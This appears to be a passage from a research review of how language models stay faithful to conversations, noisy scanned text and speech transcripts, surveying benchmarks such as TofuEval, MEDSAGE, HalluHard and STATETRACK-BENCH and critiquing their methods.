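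They also credited statements to the wrong speaker more often. These misattributions made up 58% of their errors about who or what a phrase referred to, compared with 5% of BART's. Sarcasm also led to errors, as when one summary said Alyssa liked a singer's performance of the national anthem that she had been making fun of.

Ferracane and colleagues argue that some circumstantial inferences are reasonable in everyday chat, much like the additions that FaithBench labels benign. Such inferences are riskier in medicine, where a model might conclude that a patient has diabetes because the doctor talked about blood sugar.

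The newer models' errors were harder to detect automatically. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each summary was consistent with its conversation, its balanced accuracy was 73.0% for the older models and 60.3% for the newer ones. Giving it a separate prompt for each type of error, a few examples and a second check raised these figures to 75.6% and 70.3%. QAFactEval, the question-based detector, scored only 39.8% on the newer models, which is worse than guessing. This may be due to a mistake in the test, because the paper describes treating scores above a threshold as unfaithful, but a high QAFactEval score indicates a faithful summary.

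### Interviews and council meetings

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) used longer conversations: 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, of 800 to 1,200 words each. Five models summarised what the speakers said about a given topic, and linguists checked every sentence of the summaries.

| Summaries with at least one error (%) | Interviews, main topic | Interviews, minor topic | Meetings, main topic | Meetings, minor topic |
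|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 19.8 |
| Average of five models | 37.2 | 46.0 | 30.4 | 43.6 |

The models date from 2023, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of error are of more lasting interest. Some summaries made a tentative statement sound settled. For example, a court ruling that could let some students graduate became one that "has allowed" them to. Others presented a speaker's opinion as fact, such as one guest's view that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves.

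When a conversation barely mentioned the topic, most of the models relied on knowledge from their training to fill in what was missing. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often strayed from the topic or wrote that the speakers hadn't discussed it.

GPT-4 was much better at judging sentences about minor topics (80.2% balanced accuracy for interviews and 90.3% for meetings) than sentences about main topics (64.9% and 67.5%). Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because material from outside the source is fairly easy to spot, and summaries of main topics contain less of it. A summary sentence that drops "could" or "in my opinion" still closely resembles the source.

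### Medical consultations

More recent work on conversations has focused on medicine, where software now drafts notes from what doctors and patients say. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 18 set-ups for writing clinical notes with a language model. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences, and Asgari and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.

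This hallucination rate is per sentence, so if errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination. For comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo made errors in 4.4% of its sentences about the main topics of meetings in TofuEval and 8.8% of those about the main topics of interviews, though the tasks and the definitions of an error differ.

The 1.47% also combines all 18 set-ups, so it isn't the error rate of any one system. By improving the prompts and workflow, Asgari and colleagues brought major errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. The researchers all list an affiliation with Tortus AI, which develops this kind of software, so they have an interest in showing that such notes can be safe.

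Their figure is at the bottom of the published range. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates probably vary this much because the studies differed in what they summarised and what they counted as hallucinations, as well as in the models they tested.

### Is colloquial wording itself the problem?

None of these studies shows how much of the error comes from colloquial wording, because conversations differ from news articles in many other ways. A direct test would give models the same conversation twice, once in colloquial wording and once in fully explicit wording.

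*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes colloquial phrasing but doesn't isolate its effect. The benchmark has 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. From real chatbot failures, the researchers identified three things that make a conversation harder: length, irrelevant topics and colloquial phrasing, which leaves requirements and references less explicit. They write that they vary these independently, but they report scores by model and by the skill each task requires, not by how colloquial the wording is.

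One of its tasks shows why a model can't always avoid circumstantial inference. A user complains about cat hair on the couch and, more than forty turns later, asks for flowers for the home and suggests lilies. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so the model has to infer that the user owns a cat, although she never says so. Using that inference to choose safe flowers is sensible, but a summary that reported "The user said that she owns a cat" would still attribute to her a statement she didn't make.

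Other tasks depend on working out what a pronoun refers to. In one, the user asks "Does it still go that way?", where "it" means a kind of refund request from a dozen turns earlier, not the one just discussed. Scores on this group of tasks ranged from 20.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 78.0% for Grok 4.5. But these tasks also place the pronoun far from its referent, with another plausible referent in between, so the scores don't measure the difficulty of pronouns alone.

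A side experiment suggests, indirectly, that explicit wording helps. On tasks with a casually mentioned fact, like the cat hair, 17 models averaged 53.4% when the conversation included earlier replies by GPT-5.5, and 41.2% when the researchers removed those replies. GPT-5.5 had often turned the hint into an explicit requirement, such as choosing plants that are safe for pets. But the replies also repeated the fact and put it closer to the final question, which may also have helped.

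Hy-MultiTurn measures whether an answer meets the task's requirements, which is broader than faithfulness. GPT-5.5, the best model, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues selected the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so this score is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The results also may not apply to English, whose speakers leave out the subject of a sentence less often than Chinese speakers do.

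### Spaces inside words

Scanning a page or copying text from a PDF can put spaces inside words, so that "international" becomes "int er nation al". To measure the effect, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, put spaces into a chosen share of the gaps between letters, from none to all. They gave models two versions of a document and asked which lines were missing from the second or, in another test, had been added to it. The documents were contracts, code changes and collections of mathematics problems.

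For Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, scores fell at moderate levels of damage, then partly recovered as damage increased further and nearly every letter was separated from the next. The other three model families didn't show this dip clearly, and Grok's scores mostly fell. The dip was weaker when the task was to find added lines. In that task, it was clearest for Claude on the mathematics documents, where the score fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 (1 is perfect) and then rose again.

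Tong and colleagues attribute the dip to how models split text into tokens. An intact "notice" is a familiar word, and "n o t i c e" is at least a regular string of letters, but the partly spaced "no ti ce" contains fragments that belong to other words. The researchers propose that models process nearly intact text by words and fully spaced text by letters, and that neither approach works well on a mixture.

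They tested this explanation in several ways:

- Adding three worked examples to the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the model hadn't misunderstood the task. They tried this only with Gemini on contracts.
- Extra spaces and tabs between words had almost no effect, so the damage has to be inside words.
- When they put spaces only after the first letter of a word, the dip largely disappeared in contracts and mathematics problems.
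- The variety of tokens in the text rose and then fell as damage increased, roughly mirroring the scores.

From the third test, the paper concludes that the dip comes from the irregularity of the damage rather than its amount. That doesn't follow, because the regular version also does much less damage. A ten-letter word has nine gaps, and this version fills at most one of them. The dip may be missing partly because the text was never damaged enough to cause it.

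The fourth test is weak evidence too. The researchers had predicted that the variety of tokens would peak near the level of damage where scores were lowest, but it peaked at a lower level. They also measured it with a single OpenAI tokenizer, although Gemini and Claude divide text differently. It is plausible that the models have two ways of processing text, but nobody has confirmed this by looking inside them.

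The effect also depends on the task. When the models solved short mathematics problems one at a time, only Gemini showed the dip, while GPT-5.2 and Claude stayed nearly perfect at every level of damage. Broken words probably have more chances to cause errors when a model compares two long documents line by line.

All these tests measure problem-solving or the ability to find changed lines, not faithfulness. Tong and colleagues didn't test summaries or questions about a document. They describe moderate damage as typical of scanned text, but if half the gaps between letters contained spaces, the scan would be very bad, with four or five spaces in a ten-letter word.

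### How models recover from damaged text

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, examined what happens inside a model when it answers correctly despite damaged text. They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, common-sense and reading questions. They deleted words, replaced words with common ones, shuffled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer intact.

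Here accuracy fell steadily as damage increased, with no recovery at the highest levels. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm. This is consistent with the results on stray spaces, because a word with a space between every letter still has all its letters in order, unlike a deleted word.

To trace how a model recovers from damaged text, the researchers ran it on clean and damaged versions of the same text. They copied internal values from the clean run into the damaged run at chosen positions and measured how much this changed the score of the correct answer. In early layers, copying had the most effect at the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at intact words, and eventually most of the effect was at the position where the model writes its answer. The model therefore seems to make up for the damage gradually, using information from the rest of the text.

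A small model that the researchers had trained only on undamaged number sequences showed the same pattern, so this ability doesn't require training on damaged text. Such training did help, though: after further training on moderately damaged sequences, the small model's accuracy fell to 50% at 90% corruption, rather than at 40%.

A simple classifier could often predict failure from the model's internal state after the first layer. Its AUC averaged 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. Checking the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk would catch about 26% of the failures, compared with 10% if the same number of inputs were chosen at random. A system could use this prediction to ask for a clearer copy before it answers.

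Garg and Beck count a recovery as successful if the answer is correct, but a correct answer isn't necessarily faithful to a source. The science and common-sense questions come without a source text, so a model may answer them from its training. Even with a source, a model that correctly guesses a deleted word gets full credit for an answer the damaged text no longer supports.

### Misheard words

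Speech recognition can omit, add or replace words. The word error rate is the number of these mistakes divided by the number of words actually spoken. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, also counted words assigned to the wrong speaker, an error that could turn the doctor's suggestion into the patient's decision even if every word were transcribed correctly.

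*MEDSAGE* (Binici, Kashyap and colleagues, 2024) studied how speech recognition errors affect medical notes, using recordings of 57 consultations performed by actors. In its examples, "took a Tylenol" becomes "shook tie-and-all" and "diarrhea" becomes "diary". Two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote notes from a human transcript and from the output of three speech recognisers. The researchers then had a small Llama model clean up the automatic transcripts and repeated the test. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the medical terms in each note match those in a reference note.

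| Match of medical terms | Llama, transcript as it was | Llama, after cleaning | Mistral, transcript as it was | Mistral, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 22.1 | – | 24.5 | – |
| Whisper-large (25% word error rate) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Whisper-tiny (44%) | 19.9 | 12.7 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| Wav2vec2 (45%) | 17.0 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 20.6 |

The best recogniser did almost no harm by this measure, even though it got a quarter of the words wrong. The other two recognisers had nearly equal word error rates, but the notes based on Wav2vec2's transcripts matched fewer medical terms. Word error rate is a poor guide to a transcript's usefulness because it gives a missing "um" the same weight as a missing drug name.

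Cleaning the transcript first made the notes worse in every case except Mistral with Wav2vec2, or five of the six. Mistral with Whisper-tiny may be a second exception, because another table in the paper gives its score with the uncleaned transcript as 18.0, which is lower than its score after cleaning. Binici and colleagues suggest that the small model was bad at correcting errors and may have introduced medical terms of its own. They also cite earlier work in which correction by prompting worked only with much larger models, so this result is no reason to expect the same from a leading model in 2026.

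Training the note-writing models on transcripts with artificial recognition errors worked better, raising Mistral's score from 20.8 to 24.2 with the best of three training mixtures.

These scores measure overall quality, not faithfulness. Even with a perfect transcript, Llama's notes scored only 22.1, mostly because there are many acceptable ways to write a note. A faithful note can score badly if it includes different details from the reference note.

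Errors in automatic transcripts affected the details of summaries more than the gist in *Increasing Faithfulness in Human-Human Dialog Summarization with Spoken Language Understanding Tasks* (Akani, Favre and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared summaries of French calls to the Paris transport authority with reference summaries. Using automatic transcripts instead of manual ones lowered the match in names, dates and numbers from 0.51 to 0.43 with a good recogniser and to 0.31 with a poor one. A classifier could still identify the purpose of the call from the summary about as often (77% of the time with manual transcripts, and 76% and 75% with automatic ones).

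With the good recogniser, the summaries mainly left out more names and numbers. They included 36% of those in the reference summary, down from 48%, but the share of their own names and numbers that matched the reference hardly changed (54% and 53%). With the poor recogniser, both shares fell sharply. These figures measure agreement with a reference summary, and Akani and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to check whether the summaries are faithful.

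### Should a summary match the transcript or the speaker?

Suppose a patient says she takes hydroxyzine for itching, and the speech recogniser writes "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure. A model summarising the transcript might correct the word to "hydroxyzine" without flagging the change. The summary would then be faithful to what the patient said but contradict the transcript. If the model copied "hydralazine" instead, the summary would match the transcript but be wrong about what she takes.

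A detector that sees only the transcript would flag the correct summary and pass the dangerous one. Choosing summaries by their agreement with the transcript has the same drawback. Akani and colleagues generated several summaries of each call and picked the one with the fewest names that did not appear in the transcript. This slightly improved the average match with the reference summaries, but if the recogniser has misheard a name, the method favours a summary that repeats the mistake.

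The right reference depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the summarising model alone, the fair reference is the transcript it was given, since it never received the recording. But a doctor who relies on the note needs to know whether it reports what the patient said. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* describes a test of this. Seven products received recordings of eight simulated consultations, and evaluators compared the resulting notes with human-validated transcripts. This test counts speech recognition errors that reach the note and doesn't penalise a product for correcting one.

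Checking a summary against both the transcript and the recording shows where an error arose. If a statement matches the transcript but not the recording, the recogniser made the mistake and the summariser repeated it. If it matches neither, the summariser probably introduced the error. If it matches only the recording, the summariser has corrected a mistake in the transcript. Omissions need a separate judgment because writing a record involves deciding what matters, rather than keeping to what people said as a transcriber does, as *For the record* points out in a review of clinical speech software.

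Rewarding a model for silently correcting a transcript is risky even when the correction is right, because the same kind of guess will sometimes be wrong. If a transcript mentions hydralazine and itching, a model might change the drug to hydroxyzine, which treats itching. But the patient might really take hydralazine for her blood pressure and have mentioned the itching separately. A note that says "hydralazine in the transcript, possibly hydroxyzine" lets the doctor ask her. This works only if something in the transcript looks wrong. If a plumber says "fifty", the recogniser writes "fifteen" and both figures make sense, neither the model nor a detector can identify the error from the transcript, and only someone who checks the recording will find it.

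## What changes when the source is spread over conversation turns?

In a conversation, the facts a model needs may be spread over several messages, with the model's own replies between them. For example, a traveller might ask for a hotel room for two, mention her sister in a later message, and then ask for the price. She has given the model every fact it needs, but it may overlook one of her messages or rely on something it wrote that she never said.

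A long conversation is also a long text, so length can cause errors here too. Researchers measure the effect of the turns themselves by giving models the same task both in one message and split across several.

### The same task, whole and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Each later message adds at most one of the other facts.

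Splitting a task over several turns changes its wording as well as when the model receives each piece. The models therefore also received all the pieces as a list in a single message. If a model does well on the original task and the list but badly on the split version, the new wording didn't cause the drop.

GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece of information to reveal next and rephrasing it to fit the conversation. The models were not told that more information was coming. A conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal, so a model could make several attempts.

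The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with ten runs of each version of each task. Scores on the joined-up version averaged 95.1% of those on the whole version. Scores on the split version were 39% lower than on the whole version. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. (A figure caption in the paper gives 35%.)

| Score out of 100 | Whole | Joined up | Split |
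|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| o3, mathematics | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1, summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |
| o3, summaries | 30.7 | 30.4 | 26.5 |

Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Real users seldom divide up information this strictly. But when Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with as few as two pieces.

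These models date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, some much newer. Splitting the tasks still lowered the newer models' average scores, by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, but this was less than GPT-4o's drop of 19.3 points.

### Lost ability or lost reliability?

A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at a task or that its results vary more from one attempt to the next. Laban and Hayashi separate the two with percentiles of the scores from the ten runs:

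aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Splitting the tasks across turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that splitting mainly harms reliability.

That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong, so each run scores either 100 or 0:

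| Correct runs out of ten | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that drops from ten correct runs to three loses no aptitude by this definition, and one that drops from eight to three shows no change on either measure. The finding therefore means that models can still solve many of the split tasks on some attempts, which is little help to someone who asks only once.

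Reducing the randomness in how the model picks its words doesn't fix its unreliability on tasks split over several turns. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on tasks given all at once, but it stayed at around 30 on split tasks, even when the simulated user had the lowest setting too.

### Task success and faithfulness

These scores measure whether a model completes a task, not whether it is faithful to the conversation. If a model says Jay needs three hours, it may have ignored the message about melting, which would be unfaithful, or it may have read every message correctly and made an arithmetic mistake. In the coding tasks, a model fails when its program doesn't pass the tests, even if its reply contains no false statement about the user's messages.

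The summary task comes closest to testing faithfulness. The model has to answer a query from about twenty documents and cite them, and a judge model scores how much of the relevant information the summary covers and whether its citations are accurate. GPT-4.1's score halved when the task was split across turns. Because the score combines the two measures, the drop could come from omissions, wrong citations or both.

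Laban and Hayashi's explanation for the drop relates more directly to faithfulness. They found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those early answers. A model might reply "three hours" before the user mentions the melting, which is a reasonable guess. If it keeps that figure afterwards, it is relying on its own guess over what the user said. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, and the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer than the others', which may be why reasoning didn't help.

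One experiment supports this explanation. Each split conversation was given a final message that repeated every fact, so the model had the same information in one place as in the joined-up version. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 on the joined-up version but only 76.6 at the end of the split conversation, so something in the earlier conversation was lowering its score.

### Removing the model's own replies

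The model's own earlier replies are a likely cause of the lost accuracy. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* using mathematics problems split across turns. They kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with a placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. Models had originally failed some of the problems they solved only without their replies because they invented a detail early on and carried it through the conversation. In another case, faulty reasoning in an earlier reply had led the model to declare the problem impossible.

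The researchers then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for the same thing in 729 GPT-5.2 replies from real conversations. It judged that 104 of them (14.3%) were contaminated by material from an earlier reply. In 39 cases, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier approach despite new instructions. In 30 it reused code that no longer applied, and in 27 it repeated a false fact. One user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. GPT-5.2 carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug.

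Huang and colleagues tested whether the length of the history alone caused the errors by replacing the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages of the same length and having GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 errors of these three kinds disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge was checking for material carried over from an earlier reply, and the passages contained no mistaken facts about the user's topic to carry over. In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 evidently took the passages for its own replies, since it apologised for them and called them "unrelated garbage text".

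Huang and colleagues varied how much history a model was given in ordinary conversations and had GPT-5 compare the resulting answers. Answers based on one-sentence summaries of the model's earlier replies were often better than those based on the full replies. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality slightly, and removing the user's earlier messages as well lowered it a lot. About 36% of the users' later messages, such as new questions on other subjects, could be understood without the earlier conversation, so these conversations depend on their history much less than the split tasks do.

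Li and colleagues measured the effect of earlier replies on a larger scale. They took finished conversations from the split tasks, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100.

Splitting the tasks had lowered the five models' scores by about 18.6 points on average, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss. The effect differed by task, with scores rising by 22.3 points where the model had to issue software commands but falling by 13.3 points on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower overall without its replies. On tasks marked right or wrong, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures.

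A model's earlier replies can apparently help its later answers as well as harm them. A draft program, for example, gives the model something to build on. In Hy-MultiTurn, the Chinese benchmark, removing GPT-5.5's earlier replies lowered scores because those replies had often stated explicitly what the user only hinted at.

Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the long replacements raised scores by 6.8 points and the short ones by 6.9, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the text.

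The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had lowered the score. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because all the right-or-wrong tasks in this group had failed and could only stay the same or improve, and because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. Chance also played some part. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

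Most single replacements (57.6%) changed nothing, and how recent a reply was didn't predict whether it mattered. Deleting only the harmful replies would therefore require some other way to recognise them, which the study doesn't provide. The experiment also keeps the user's messages fixed, whereas a real person whose question was answered with "Acknowledged" would probably have written something else next.

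Repeating the user's facts is a simpler remedy, but it recovered only part of the lost score. When every message repeated all the facts so far, GPT-4o's score on the split tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 on whole tasks. The single recap at the end raised it to 76.6, but in a real conversation the system can't be set to recap before the last message, because which message will be last isn't known in advance.

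### Searching at every turn

In retrieval-augmented generation, the conversation also determines which passages the model receives. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that require facts from several passages. They combined ten models with seven search methods and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations.

A user's message can be a poor search query on its own. For example, one message describes something only as created by "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", so a query containing just that message leaves out what was created. Handa and Azad therefore tried two kinds of query. With all the user's messages so far in the query, answers scored 11.7% lower than when the user asked the whole question at once. With only the latest message, they scored 16.3% lower.

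The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Each score is based on the best answer the model gave at any point in the conversation, which favours the split version because it allows more attempts. Without search, the drop was 17%, though from a much lower starting score. Search improved the answers, but splitting the question still made them worse.

Part of the loss came from wording. BM25, which matches keywords, found 45.6% of the necessary passages when given the whole questions, but only 18.6% when given the same facts joined into a list of conversational remarks. Methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords lost much less from the rewording.

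Even when the whole and split versions had both retrieved every necessary passage, the split version scored 11.6 points lower out of 100. Handa and Azad attribute the gap to models failing to combine evidence from different turns.

Another possible reason is that the model no longer had all the evidence when it answered. In the set-up the paper describes, the model answers from the user's messages, its own earlier replies and the passages found for the current message. Passages from earlier searches don't appear to stay in its input, yet the 11.6-point comparison may count a passage as retrieved whenever any search found it. If so, the remedy would be to keep those passages rather than to improve the model, which can't be faithful to passages it no longer has.

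The loss also varied between models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but lost 5.4 points with the fuller query, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

### Citing sources over several turns

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, measures hallucinations in conversation more directly. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, another language model generates the user's follow-up question, so each conversation contains three replies. Each question outside programming includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

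The judge extracts claims from the replies, searches the web for the works cited and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the cited work exists and supports what the model says about it. In one example, a reply cites a real paper on the SimpleQA test and says that the test's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails even though the paper exists.

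The judge agreed with people 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. Those figures come from only ten replies, which contained just over 120 claims in total.

HalluHard doesn't test faithfulness to a text the user supplies. The model chooses its own sources, often from memory, and the judge checks what it says about them. Models with web search come closer to the situation in this report because they can read a source before describing it. These are results from the February 2026 paper:

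| Hallucination rate (%) | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, all subjects | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, all subjects | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research: reference not real | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research: source doesn't support the claim | 83.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, research: reference not real | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, research: source doesn't support the claim | 73.8 | 51.6 |

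(The overall rates average the share of wrong claims in three subjects with the share of faulty replies in programming.) Web search almost eliminated invented references, but models still often attributed claims to real papers that didn't support them. Some of these errors may have come from seeing only part of a paper rather than misreading it, because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found.

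Hallucination rates rose over the course of conversations about law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they measured the share of wrong references from the first reply that appeared again later in the research conversations. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

Repetition therefore happens, but more than three-quarters of each model's wrong references never came back. This count would miss any case where a model built on a mistake without repeating the reference. Another possible cause is that the follow-up questions were harder, since users tend to ask about details after getting a general answer. In the programming conversations, by contrast, the hallucination rate fell over time, which Fan and colleagues explain by the requests becoming narrower, from building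 a whole program to fixing one function. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to ask the same follow-up question with and without the earlier mistakes in the conversation.

### Remembering without obeying

A model can also remember what a user said but fail to act on it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, STATETRACK-BENCH. Early in each conversation, the user states a lasting rule, such as that every answer must have exactly three bullet points. The user then asks other questions without repeating the rule, including some that invite longer answers.

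At a chosen turn, the researchers make two copies of the conversation. In one, the user asks the next question, and a judge decides whether the reply answers it and follows the rule. In the other, the user asks the model to list the rules it has been given. Because the copies are separate, asking about the rule can't remind the model to follow it.

Seven models failed 79 of 875 tests in total. In 70 of those failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but when it is excluded, the models could still state the rule in a similar share of failures, 27 of 32. The average success rate stayed between 90% and 92% over the first twelve turns, with no steady decline. In a smaller test of three models that ran to 50 turns, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5%.

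The 88.6% probably overstates how often models break a rule they remember, because a reply that followed the rule but answered the question badly also counted as a failure. When Zhu and Yuan scored the two requirements separately on 70 replies, DeepSeek-v4-Flash followed the rule in all ten of its replies but passed both requirements in only five.

Other results in the paper are inconsistent, so the exact percentages are doubtful. In the same set of 70, Gemini never stated the rule correctly, but in the main test it did so in 43 of its 47 failures. GPT-5.4-mini's overall score is 98.4%, but its scores on the five kinds of rule average 89.0%.

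Some failures also occur because a model remembers a rule but miscounts. In a further test of six models at 50 turns, every model could state the rules about numbers, but the models broke these rules in 5 of 24 cases. All five involved counting something in the reply itself, such as its words.

Most of these rules concern form, so breaking one doesn't misstate the source. Models followed rules about facts, such as a name or a preference the user had mentioned, more often than any other kind. But the gap between recalling information and using it also matters for faithfulness. A model that correctly answers "Who is coming on the trip?" may still give a price for the wrong number of people. Du and colleagues found a similar gap with long texts, where a model could recite the necessary information perfectly and still use it badly.

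In Zhu and Yuan's remedy, the system shows the model a list of the current rules at every turn, turns each rule into a test that software can run, and asks for a new reply, up to twice, if the first one fails. At turn 12, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 78.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88.0% to 96.0%. The list alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance and increased the amount of text processed by about 13%.

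The list has to be up to date. In another test, the user changed or cancelled the rule partway through. The models wrongly followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases without any list, 26 with an outdated list, and none with a corrected list. The same would apply to a list of facts. If it still says "two guests" after the sister has joined the trip, a model that would otherwise have got the price right could get it wrong.

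### Checking a reply against a conversation

A detector that checks replies for faithfulness needs a rule for which parts of the conversation count as evidence. The rule matters most when one of the model's earlier replies contains a mistake.

Suppose the traveller writes that she and her husband want to stay three nights at a guesthouse that charges €120 a night. The model replies that two nights will cost €240. She doesn't notice the mistake, and writes that her sister is coming too and that an extra bed costs €30 a night. The model correctly replies that the new price is €150 a night. When she asks what the whole stay will cost, it answers, "For the three of you, two nights will cost €300."

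A checker can split that last reply into three claims:

| Claim | The user's messages | The model's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| There are three guests | support it | don't give a number |
| The stay is two nights | contradict it: she said three | support it |
| The total is €300 | contradict it: 3 × €150 = €450 | support it: 2 × €150 = €300 |

The last two claims are unfaithful to what the user said but consistent with what the model said. If a detector treats the whole conversation as the source, it will find support for both "two nights" and "three nights". A method such as SummaC, which scores each claim against every source sentence and keeps the highest score, would probably accept the wrong number because the model's first reply supports it.

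A checker that ignored the model's replies would avoid this problem, but it would be unable to interpret some of the user's messages. If the model suggests two guesthouses and the user writes "The second one, please", the checker needs the model's message to identify her choice. It should therefore use the replies to interpret what the user says, but not as evidence for facts that only she can supply. It should check facts from elsewhere, such as a price the model looked up, against the page they came from. If the user changes her mind, her latest statement should take precedence.

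VISTA, a method for checking dialogue, splits replies into claims in this way and verifies each one against the sources and the conversation history. Whether it counted the two-night claim as supported would depend on how it treated the model's own earlier replies.

Other tests avoid the question by fixing the right answer in advance. Fan and colleagues describe KnowMT-Bench as checking whether a model's replies contradict a reference answer or a set of required facts. This makes an error carried over from an earlier turn easy to catch if it concerns one of those facts, but someone has to prepare the facts for every conversation. HaluEval's conversation task mostly swaps one name in a single reply, so it doesn't show whether a detector can follow an error from one turn to the next.

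An error inherited from an earlier turn also complicates the hallucination rate. Two of the model's three replies to the traveller are unfaithful, but both come from a single misreading. Counting both shows how often she received wrong information. A researcher who wants to know how often the model misreads a message should count only the first.

Researchers can test whether a checker handles such cases by planting errors, because they then know where each error is. K-FinHallu, a hallucination benchmark, uses planted errors and includes "reconfirm" questions. Requests for confirmation are generally hard to handle because the user may repeat the model's mistake. If the traveller asks, "So it's €300 for two nights?", her latest message seems to support the wrong number of nights. She may have decided on a shorter stay, or she may have trusted the model. A plain "yes" would be risky, and so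 would changing the total to €450 without telling her. The safest reply is to tell her that she originally asked for three nights, which would cost €450, and ask which she wants.
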